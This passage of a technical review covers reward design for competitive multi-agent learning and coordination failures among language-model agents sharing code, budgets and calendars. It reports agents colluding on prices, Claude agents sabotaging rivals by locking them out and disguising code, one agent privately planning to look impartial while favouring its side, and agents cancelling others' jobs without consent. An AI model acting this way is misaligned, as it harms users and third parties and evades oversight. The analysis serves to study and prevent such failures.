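The zero win rate shows that learning failed, but not how often the agents had stopped placing bombs. The evidence that they became passive is mostly Resnick and colleagues' account, which doesn't include a count. Their account does fit the incentives, because early in training a passive agent wins whenever its clumsy opponents blow themselves up. When both sides are passive, neither dies, and an agent that tries placing a bomb will probably do worse than one that doesn't.

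#### What helped

*Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) combined a similar safety filter with a series of scripted opponents that never placed bombs, so every win had to come from the learner's own attack. The game's standard opponent was unsuitable because learners could beat it without using bombs, by standing diagonally next to it so that its own bomb trapped it, and this trick failed against other opponents. The team won about 70% of games against opponents that stood still, but never more than 20% against opponents that moved. Nearly all the other games were draws, with a final reward of zero, which probably slowed learning.

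Skynet came second among the learning agents in a 2018 competition. It beat the standard opponent 70% of the time, but won only about 10% of games against a version of that opponent that placed a bomb only when it was sure to kill. Teammates also shared the reward for winning, which can hide a passive member, so a designer should count each agent's attacks.

A planning program can also supply the successful attempts that learners rarely make. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had a planner play some of the training games, and the learner practised imitating it. On a smaller board with two players, this learner improved faster and reached a better policy than one trained with the standard method. A planner that simulated 75 futures per move helped more than one that simulated 150, perhaps because the slower planner produced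 fewer examples.

Huynh and colleagues instead adjusted the reward for exploring. Their agent's total reward was

α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × game reward, with α = 1 − tanh(1.2 × x)

where x is the average number of opponents killed per game. α is 1 when the agent kills nobody, 0.17 when it kills one opponent and 0.02 when it kills both. If a harder opponent makes its performance fall, the exploration reward comes back. Agents whose exploration reward faded on a fixed schedule got stuck at the second of three scripted opponents. This is only a limited comparison, because a slower schedule might have worked.

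Learning to attack let the finished agent win 96% of its games against Skynet, an earlier learning agent that had struggled with the same problem. It won at most 30% against agents that planned ahead by searching possible moves or communicated with their teammates.

### Stalling

Teams stall when both prefer waiting to taking a risk, so matches run to the time limit or repeat the same few moves. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw d. A team that attacks wins with probability p and otherwise loses. Attacking is better than waiting for a draw when

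2p − 1 > d

If a draw is worth 0, halfway between a win and a loss, a team should attack only if it expects to win more than half the time, so in an even contest both teams may wait. Scoring a draw as a loss makes any chance of winning worth taking. Kartal and colleagues did this in Pommerman, as did Bansal and colleagues in their wrestling game.

Under this rule, a team that can no longer win has no reason to hold out for a draw. The game also stops being zero-sum, since both sides can lose. Two teams that meet repeatedly could then do better by taking turns to win than by fighting to a series of draws.

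A time limit stops a match from going on forever, but it doesn't make waiting less attractive if the match ends in a draw when time runs out. Giving the win to the team with more points works better, because the team that is behind then has to act. The leading team may still run down the clock, so the designer should check that the trailing team can reach its opponents.

Shrinking the arena stops agents from keeping apart. Under Resnick and colleagues' Pommerman competition rules, the organisers replay a drawn game. If the replay is also a draw, they run it again with walls that close in until somebody wins. Agents that will compete under this rule should also train under it. Skynet trained on boards of fixed size, although the competition used collapsing walls that could kill agents at the edge. A shrinking arena should also leave some space worth holding, unlike Fanti's safe zone, which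 soon vanished.

The third remedy is a penalty for each step that passes. *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) reports that fighting agents needed this penalty to stop them from stalling or repeating loops of actions. Oh and colleagues varied the penalty to make agents more or less aggressive. Aggressive agents lost 0.008 points per step, balanced agents lost 0.004, and defensive agents lost nothing. Aggressive agents also lost the most points for keeping their distance.

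If the penalty per step is too large, an agent may lose on purpose to end the game. Oh and colleagues discounted later rewards by 0.5% per step, so an aggressive agent's discounted future penalties added up to at most 0.008 / 0.005 = 1.6 points. Losing the game subtracted 10 points, so giving up was worse than playing on. In general, the penalty per step divided by the discount per step should be well below the penalty for losing.

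It is also possible to discourage stalling without retraining. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that kept moving a piece back and forth to threaten another, and sometimes drew games it could have won. In Stratego, a long period without attacks ends in a draw, and the agent could see how close this was, on a scale r from 0 to 1. The researchers replaced r with

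1 − (1 − r)^α

With α = 2, for example, a game halfway to a draw appears to be three-quarters of the way there. There was also a limit on how often the agent could repeat a threat. Changing r works only if the agent has already learned to act as a draw approaches.

### Temporary rewards for beginners

Bansal and colleagues' agents, like the ants in Arena, earned a second reward at every step for basic skills, such as standing up and moving towards a goal. The reward at step t was

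α × skill reward + (1 − α) × match reward

with the match reward arriving only at the end. α fell steadily to zero, so agents usually trained with the skill reward for only the first 10–15% of training. After that, winning was all that counted.

According to OpenAI's *competitive self play*, agents in the wrestling game earned more for being near the centre of the ring. Both wrestlers therefore had a reason to go there and were likely to meet, even though none of the temporary rewards was for touching the opponent. They could then learn how to push each other out.

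A permanent bonus for contact can reward agents more for staying in contact than for trying to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrestling match lasts at most 500 steps, a win is worth 1,000 points, and a loss or draw is worth −1,000. Each wrestler also earns 3 points for every step in contact. If two equal wrestlers fight and one wins after 50 steps in contact, they average 150 points each. If they lean on each other until time runs out, each earns 1,500 − 1,000 = 500, so leaning is the better strategy. With a bonus of 1 point per step, leaning would leave each with −500 points, while fighting would average 50, so they would do better to fight.

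Some permanent bonuses are harder to abuse. In their penalty shootout, Bansal and colleagues gave the goalkeeper 500 extra points for touching the ball, but only if it also prevented a goal, so it couldn't collect the bonus just by touching the ball over and over. They found this made its behaviour look more realistic.

Weighting damage dealt more heavily than damage taken is another permanent way to encourage attacks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents for five fighting games, and in three of the games the reward counted a point of damage dealt three times as much as a point taken. An agent that takes two points of damage for each one it deals is rewarded for the exchange, even though it will probably lose the match. A bonus or penalty at the end partly offsets this, but a designer should check that more aggressive agents also win more often.

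Extra rewards may be unnecessary with enough training. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained with and without them for an online strategy game. After 24 hours, the agents with extra rewards led by 150 Elo points, which means winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead was 90 points, or about 63%. The final agent trained much longer on wins and losses alone and became superhuman. In an earlier project, self-play without extra rewards led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, so the benefit of extra rewards depends on the training system and computing power as well as the game.

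### Collusion

Teams that engage with each other may learn to cooperate because it earns them more reward than competing. This cooperation is a failure if the designer wanted a contest, or if the contest represents a market where customers would pay higher prices as a result.

Anthropic placed groups of three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers set prices and customers prefer the cheapest. The sellers had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without direct communication, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

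In a single round, each seller should undercut the others slightly and take all the customers, which pushes the price down towards cost. Repeated rounds change this. Suppose n sellers share the profit equally at a high price, and undercutting earns one of them the whole profit once but leads to a price war that ends all profit. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

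δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With three sellers, δ must be at least 67%, and with eight it must be at least 87.5%. Adding sellers should therefore make collusion harder to sustain, though it evidently didn't prevent collusion in Anthropic's experiment.

The agreements on minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also reach the same price if they competed fully. The gap between price and cost matters more, but Anthropic doesn't give the final prices or the number of runs. It attributes the collusion partly to the agents' similarity, since copies of a model tend to make the same choices. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, that similarity lowered the agents' own rewards, because they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time.

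#### Bids and production

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied agents running on Gemini Pro in two other games. The first is the Tullock contest from the discussion of prizes, in which agents bid for shares of a resource and each pays its bid. If the resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and earns 0.5, but each would earn 0.9 if both bid 0.1.

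When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, their bids settled at the equilibrium. In ten rounds under another prompt, they lowered their bids and approached the best joint result. That prompt explained that both would gain by bidding less, advised them to signal cooperation with a low bid, and told them to punish a rival that exploited them. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out this strategy without talking to each other, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

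The second was a Cournot game, where each firm chooses how much to produce and higher total production lowers everyone's earnings per unit. In one run with two agents, both began at the equilibrium of 5 units, which earned them 25 each. One cut its production to 4, the other followed, and by round 5 both produced 3.75 and earned about 28. When the researchers made one agent produce more, the other raised its own production, then lowered it again after the first cut back. Cooperation weakened near the final round, when the agents had few future earnings left to protect.

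Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate if they have several rounds and know that both can gain, but their results are more mixed. When the prompt mentioned repeated rounds but gave no advice on cooperating, agents changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. In groups of more than two, agents that could see only the total of everyone's choices acted erratically and did not reach the cooperative result.

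That last finding suggests that publishing only totals or averages could help prevent collusion, because it would be harder to identify and punish a seller that broke an agreement. Closing the private channel was not enough, since Anthropic's sellers could still follow one another's individual prices. Designers could also change opponents after every round, mix different models, or add a scripted seller that always undercuts the others. Nobody tested these remedies in Anthropic's game.

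Scoring two teams by margin is a more direct solution, because one team can't gain unless the other loses. With three or more teams, two can still work together against a third.

### A checklist for diagnosis

If trained teams don't engage as intended, it makes sense to check the design first and the training afterwards:

1. Write a simple script that raids, blocks or trades, and play it against the trained team. If the script earns no more than a peaceful plan, avoidance may be the right choice. Improve the script once or twice, and if it still earns no more, change the resources, objects or prize.
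2. If the script does earn more, let untrained agents attempt the same action a few thousand times. If they almost never succeed, rule out fatal mistakes, start them closer to the object, or add a temporary reward.
3. Count the matches that end in a draw or run out of time. If there are many, compare the reward for a draw with the average reward for an even fight, and lower it if waiting pays more.
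4. Test the team against several held-out opponents, including an aggressive one. If its own points fall sharply, train it against a wider range of rivals.
5. Remove any bonus for contact and continue training. If contact stops but the team wins just as often, the bonus was probably paying for pointless contact.
6. Compare the teams' combined earnings with what they would earn if each played its best response for a single round. If they earn much more, read their messages and check whether their prices or bids move together. Then replace one team with a rival that undercuts, and see whether the others punish it.
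7. Change one thing at a time and repeat the training from several random starting points, since a single run may have settled into passivity or cooperation by chance.

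## Language-model agents sharing code, budgets and calendars

Designers seldom need to give agents that do office work a reason to affect each other. Two people's agents may edit the same file, spend the same budget or try to book the same appointment, even if nobody intended a contest. The designer usually wants to prevent conflict, rather than encourage it as in an arena, because conflict between agents harms the people they work for. But the design choices are much the same: how much of the resource to supply, who can take it from whom, and what each agent should try to achieve.

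### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had incompatible tasks. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine ran a Python backend (the server side of an application). One agent had to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, and at first none knew the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

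The backend was a contested object, because an agent that installed its own version replaced a rival's. All the models soon treated the interruptions as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. They disabled rivals' accounts, shut down rivals' programs and disguised their own code.

The episodes ended in one of four ways:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
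- **Truce:** all three agreed on a solution.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. According to the website hyrax.dev, 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force, though Anthropic's text doesn't give these figures.

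In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, an agent won by force, then undid the lockout and negotiated, so a truce at the end doesn't mean that the agents behaved peacefully. A designer should also record who attacked first, how long the others were locked out and whether the attacker repaired the damage. In many of the more constructive truces, agents apologised, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a background program).

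#### A contest to end the conflict

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the application's performance in each language and keep the best-performing version. In one of these runs, the Rust agent predicted in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win, and noted that it should not appear to choose measurements that favoured Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their orders.

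Self-interest could have been enough for the losers to accept a contest tilted against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a 10% chance of completing its migration if the fighting continues, because the fighting usually leaves the backend unusable. A contest that the Rust agent wins 70% of the time, and the other two 15% each, gives all three better odds than fighting.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the agents settled among themselves on an outcome that would have denied two of the three users what they asked for. Agreement between agents can also harm outsiders, as when Anthropic's pricing agents colluded. Asking a person to decide avoids this problem, but the work stops until somebody answers.

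#### What the orders caused and what the models did

The researchers gave the agents incompatible orders, which made a conflict of goals unavoidable. They also gave the agents administrator rights, without which the lockouts would have been much harder. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts happen. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't describe the case.

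However, neither the orders nor the administrator rights required sabotage, and an agent that found someone else's changes could have stopped and asked about them. Every model faced the same situation, so the large differences in how the conflicts ended are good evidence that the outcome depended partly on the model. Why Mythos 5 was more likely to reach a truce is less clear. It may have been better at working out what the others wanted, or its training may have encouraged cooperation more directly.

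A follow-up could vary the orders and the permissions separately. In one version, each agent would migrate a different part of the application, so all three could succeed. In another, the orders would still conflict, but no agent could change another's access. If agents attacked each other even when their orders were compatible, the models would be much more to blame. Mixing models from different developers would also be useful, because a truce requires every agent to accept it.

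### Sharing files or keeping apart

Anthropic also told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the shared code through pull requests, which take effect once somebody merges them.

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged very few. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because the agents working together stayed out of one another's files.

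The researchers measured this with a "code sharing" score. If p is the proportion of a file that an agent wrote, its score is

code sharing = (sum of p × (1 − p) over all files) / (sum of p over all files)

An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores 0.16 / 1.2, or about 0.13. The median agent scored low for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 shared files to a relatively high degree and still merged most of its changes.

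Human programmers also divide code into parts so they can work independently, so working in separate files isn't necessarily a failure. But a high merge rate alone doesn't show that agents can coordinate, because agents that never touch the same file have nothing to coordinate. The finished games don't show which approach was better, since they were all bad, with confusing interfaces and rules that were hard to learn.

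Separate work is best suited to tasks whose parts don't depend on each other. In another experiment, 45 agents running on Mythos Preview used a forum to coordinate a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. However, about half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, the coordinated and independent agents found a similar number of flaws per token. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to look.

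### A flooded queue

Agents can also ruin a shared resource by requesting it too often. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Agents' competing requests for a shared resource resemble a Tullock contest in which asking takes almost no effort, so each agent gains by asking more often. When they all do, their shares of the requests stay the same, but the system has far more requests to handle.

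The system could limit each agent's requests, or make an agent wait twice as long after each refusal. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends enforcing such limits in the system instead of relying on agents to restrain themselves. The size of the benefit is hard to predict, because Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system would have accepted without the flood.

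As in the pricing game, the agents' similarity probably makes the problem worse. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch (a separate line of work on the code).

### Deadlock

Suppose one agent has locked a file and is waiting for a second file, while another agent has locked the second file and is waiting for the first. In this situation, which computer scientists call a deadlock, neither agent can continue unless one releases its file.

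*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem from 1965, the standard example of deadlock. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. At each step, an agent can pick up the left or right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. The researchers also counted a game as deadlocked if the agents hadn't all eaten enough meals within 30 steps.

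When the agents acted at the same time and couldn't communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13%, probably because they rarely all did the same thing. Acting in turn prevented deadlock for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of games and Grok 4.1 in 25%, largely because their agents waited too much.

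The researchers then tried several remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Change | Games that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Some agents take the left fork first, others the right | 0% | 0.73 |
| Agents sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
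| Agents consider what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |

With one round of messages, all the agents announce their plans at once and then act, so they can't agree to change those plans. Further rounds let the agents respond to each other but required four to five times as many model calls per game. Remembering earlier steps didn't help.

The left-or-right rule has less overhead and allowed the most meals. It also provably prevents deadlock. If all the forks are taken and nobody has two, every agent must be holding the fork on the same side, which can't happen if some agents always take the left fork first and others always take the right. The equivalent for shared files is to make every agent lock files in the same order, such as alphabetically. An agent that needs files A and B then never holds B while it waits for A.

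Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules of interaction, not a model's capability, determine whether it coordinates. Their results support the claim about rules better than the claim about capability, since GPT-5.2 deadlocked much less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash under identical rules. They tested the message rounds and prompts only on Gemini. They also ran only 20 to 30 games for each remedy, so an observed deadlock rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

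### One coordinator or an agent for each person

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a more ordinary conflict, in which several people's requests compete for the same thing but leave room for compromise. They wrote 77 scenarios about a compute budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar and group bookings. They plan to release all but the three about software changes as a 74-scenario benchmark called MAMUBench.

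In each scenario, the researchers compared a single coordinator agent that served everyone with separate agents that each served one person. The separate agents could message each other in some groups but not in others. The paper calls these groups teams, but their members have no shared goal, so each agent is more like a team of one. The researchers tested up to five models in each setting: Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max.

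#### A budget too small for everyone

In one budget scenario, four researchers share 100 million tokens, but their 92 computing jobs need 288 million in total. Nadia's 40 jobs will provide evidence for a decision about a product launch, and Viktor's ten are for a paper. Omar's 40 are routine checks, and Rosa says her two can wait until Friday.

All the jobs start automatically in the evening. At their planned speed, they together use 320,000 tokens a minute, which would exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Most need about 15 hours to finish, so if nobody cuts anything, almost all the tokens are wasted. One sensible plan is to run all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's, which would use 99 million tokens. Somebody would have to compare the four requests to find a plan like this, then tell Omar and Rosa that their jobs won't run.

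Across 25 budget scenarios, the Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Messages helped, but they closed less than half of the gap between separate agents without messages and a coordinator.

The proportion of agents that took any action fell as groups grew. Among agents that could send messages, it fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. With Sonnet 5, the average number of active agents per group also fell, from about 2.6 to 1.6. An agent that cuts its own user's jobs frees tokens for everyone while its user bears the whole loss, so each agent has a reason to leave the cutting to others. The scenarios also differed between group sizes, so size may not be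 the only cause.

Agents could also cancel or shrink jobs they didn't own. GPT and Qwen agents did this without the owner's consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and never for Opus 5 agents. Sonnet 5 judged whether the owner had agreed, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, which suggests that many cancelled jobs were worth less than the jobs that used the tokens instead. Cancelling Omar's routine checks to save Nadia's evidence isn't sabotage if the aim is to protect the budget, but Omar still loses his work without being asked. A designer who measures only the group's total would favour models that interfere, so it makes sense to count separately the cancellations that the job's owner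 didn't agree to.

#### A release deadline

In the software scenarios, four people each want a pull request merged before a release. Each change must first pass automated tests, and there isn't enough time to test all four. Separate agents merged pull requests worth 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators reached 92% and 93%.

Separate agents were much worse at choosing the order of merges than these totals suggest. When two changes both went through, they merged the more valuable one first in only 19–49% of cases, compared with 97–100% for coordinators. Their totals stayed fairly high because they still merged changes worth most of the value.

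#### A full clinic

In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients call a clinic that is already fully booked. To succeed, an agent must book the patient before a deadline, usually by moving a routine appointment, and any displaced patient must get a new appointment. Between 17 and 52 agents work at once, one for each caller. Patients give all the important facts in one call in half of the scenarios, while in the rest the facts are scattered across several calls. For example, a man rings only to move a routine blood test, and his daughter later mentions to another agent that he has started a medicine that makes the test urgent.

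| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: separate agents | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

With both GPT models, scattered facts hurt the separate agents much more than the coordinators, as we would expect if the agents failed to pass information on. With Opus 5, scattering the facts made almost no difference. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to help a patient with scattered facts, one agent eventually had all the facts. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

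Messages didn't always help. In comparable episodes, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them. Even without messages, agents could see the shared calendar and patient notes, so direct messages may have taken more time than they saved.

The comparison slightly favors the coordinators, because Paliskara and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. They did this to test coordination rather than medical skill, but it excluded scenarios that were unusually hard for a coordinator.

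#### A group order

In the group bookings, one person makes a request that affects what the others can have. Darius, for example, has coeliac disease, and he asks the group in his notes not to buy him an expensive gluten-free meal because two gluten-free side dishes will do. If the group does as he asks, the order comes to $91.90, within the $92 limit.

Coordinators followed such requests in 88% of episodes with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5, compared with 44% and 37% for separate agents that could send messages. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. Messages reached an agent only when its current turn ended, so it could place the order while a message was waiting.

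Agents also made changes that went against the request in 65–77% of episodes, depending on the model. In more than half of the Claude episodes, they made unsupported claims about people, according to an Opus 5 judge. Paliskara and colleagues don't show that either behaviour caused the poor results.

#### Different users or too many agents

Replacing a coordinator with separate agents divides the work and gives each agent a different person to serve. Dividing the work may hurt performance even when all the agents have the same goal. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) compares single agents with several team structures in 260 configurations, and its title suggests that a strong model may gain little from partners.

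A third version could distinguish the two effects by using separate agents but telling them all to maximise the group's total. Conflicting interests would be the main problem if these agents did almost as well as the coordinator, but not if they did as badly as agents with different users.

### Choosing a remedy

A single coordinator is the simplest remedy if everyone will accept one. But people from different companies may not want to share an agent, and they may disagree about whose request matters most, so the researchers also tested ways to improve separate agents.

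#### Appointing a lead

In the budget scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it just gave advice. Both kinds improved results at every group size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, groups of four and eight did better than a coordinator, but groups of sixteen didn't.

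The comparison with the coordinator is biased toward the lead, because the lead's instructions always told it to spend tokens where they did the most good, while the coordinator's ended "Do your best for everyone", which may have encouraged it to divide the budget more evenly. Technical errors also forced the researchers to discard many Sonnet 5 episodes, including 121 of the 200 in which four agents had a lead with sole control and the instruction to rank by value.

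A lead was less useful elsewhere. In the hardest software scenario, a lead without further guidance made things worse, and allowing only a lead to place group orders made almost no difference. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, naming one agent as CEO had little effect. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes this to the CEO having no real control, such as the power to cancel work. That can't be the whole explanation, because the leads that only gave advice helped without any special control.

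More likely, a lead helps when the group's main problem is that nobody decides what to cut. With group orders, the main problem was unread messages, which a lead can also miss.

#### Stating the priorities

In the software scenarios, the researchers tried telling agents the release manager's order of priority. They also tried a firmer version in which the change at the bottom of the list was ruled out at once. The results for the hardest scenario, as a percentage of the best possible value, were:

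| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Separate agents | 65% | 55% |
| With a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| With a lead and the order | 45% | 67% |
| With a lead, the order and the last change ruled out | 95% | 96% |
| With the order but no lead | 97% | 67% |
| With the order and the last change ruled out, but no lead | 83% | 95% |

Opus 5 agents needed only the order, while Sonnet 5 agents also needed to know that one change would not go through. In the two easier scenarios, ruling out the last change without a lead raised Sonnet 5's results to 100% but lowered Opus 5's from about 90% to 80%. The rows that include the order cover only four or five episodes per model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

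Coordinators didn't know the official order, so these results don't show that separate agents are better than a coordinator with the same information. They do suggest that a designer should state which requests come first and which will fail if there isn't enough for everyone. In a real organisation, somebody needs the authority to decide this.

#### Giving procedural instructions

Specific instructions worked best in the clinic. The most effective set told agents to find urgent patients a same-day appointment instead of offering an alternative, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to make the booking before doing anything else. These instructions raised the success rate from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than those of their coordinators (84% and 74%), but the coordinators didn't get these instructions.

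The instruction to act on other callers' information seems to have mattered more for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 reached only 83% with a set of instructions that replaced this one with advice to stop searching for free appointments. Opus 5 got almost the same result with all three sets the researchers tried, which fits the earlier finding that Opus 5 agents often had the facts but didn't act on them.

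House rules were less effective for group orders. The rules forbade agents to order before everyone had chosen something or to change another person's items without permission. Success rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, well below the rates with coordinators. Over 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent.

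One possible reason for the difference is that a clinic agent can follow its instructions alone, by checking the calendar and booking, while an agent following the house rules has to stop and wait for somebody else.

#### Checking that agents have read their messages

The researchers then changed the ordering system so that it refused an order while the agent placing it had unread messages. They tested this by rerunning episodes in which separate agents had previously failed. Without the check, the reruns succeeded 46% of the time with Opus 5 and 30% with Sonnet 5. With the check, the rates were 73% and 62%. Comparing against the reruns without the check avoids counting successes that would have happened anyway as part of its effect.

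The check works without relying on an agent's memory or courtesy, but agents don't always follow the requests they read. In the original episodes, agents that had the request before ordering followed it only 56–68% of the time.

Adding notes to each item and requiring every affected person's agent to approve its part raised success further, to 79% and 72%, although the difference from the simple check may be due to chance. But when approval is compulsory, one inactive agent can hold up everybody. In the budget scenarios, where most agents in large groups never acted, this requirement could stop the work altogether.

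#### Limiting what agents can do

No one has reported testing any of these remedies on the three agents with incompatible orders. Stating a priority would probably help most, since a manager could have removed the conflict by choosing one language. If nobody has set a priority, the system could require agents to stop and ask a person when they find another agent undoing their work.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends that agents have only the permissions they need, and that someone other than the agents decide whether the work is acceptable. An agent without administrator rights could still overwrite a rival's version, but would find it harder to lock the rival out. Giving each agent a private copy would prevent overwriting, though someone would still have to choose which copy to use.

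### Newer models

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Mythos 5.1. The first two played in the TextCraft tournament. The conflict experiment used only Claude models, and DPBench used models now several generations old. *Worse Together* has the most current results, but it tested most of its remedies only with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

Newer models may be better at noticing and settling conflicts, as Mythos 5 was, but a designer shouldn't assume so. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to make claims it knows are false. Such an agent might negotiate a truce just as readily, but its rivals would have less reason to trust it.
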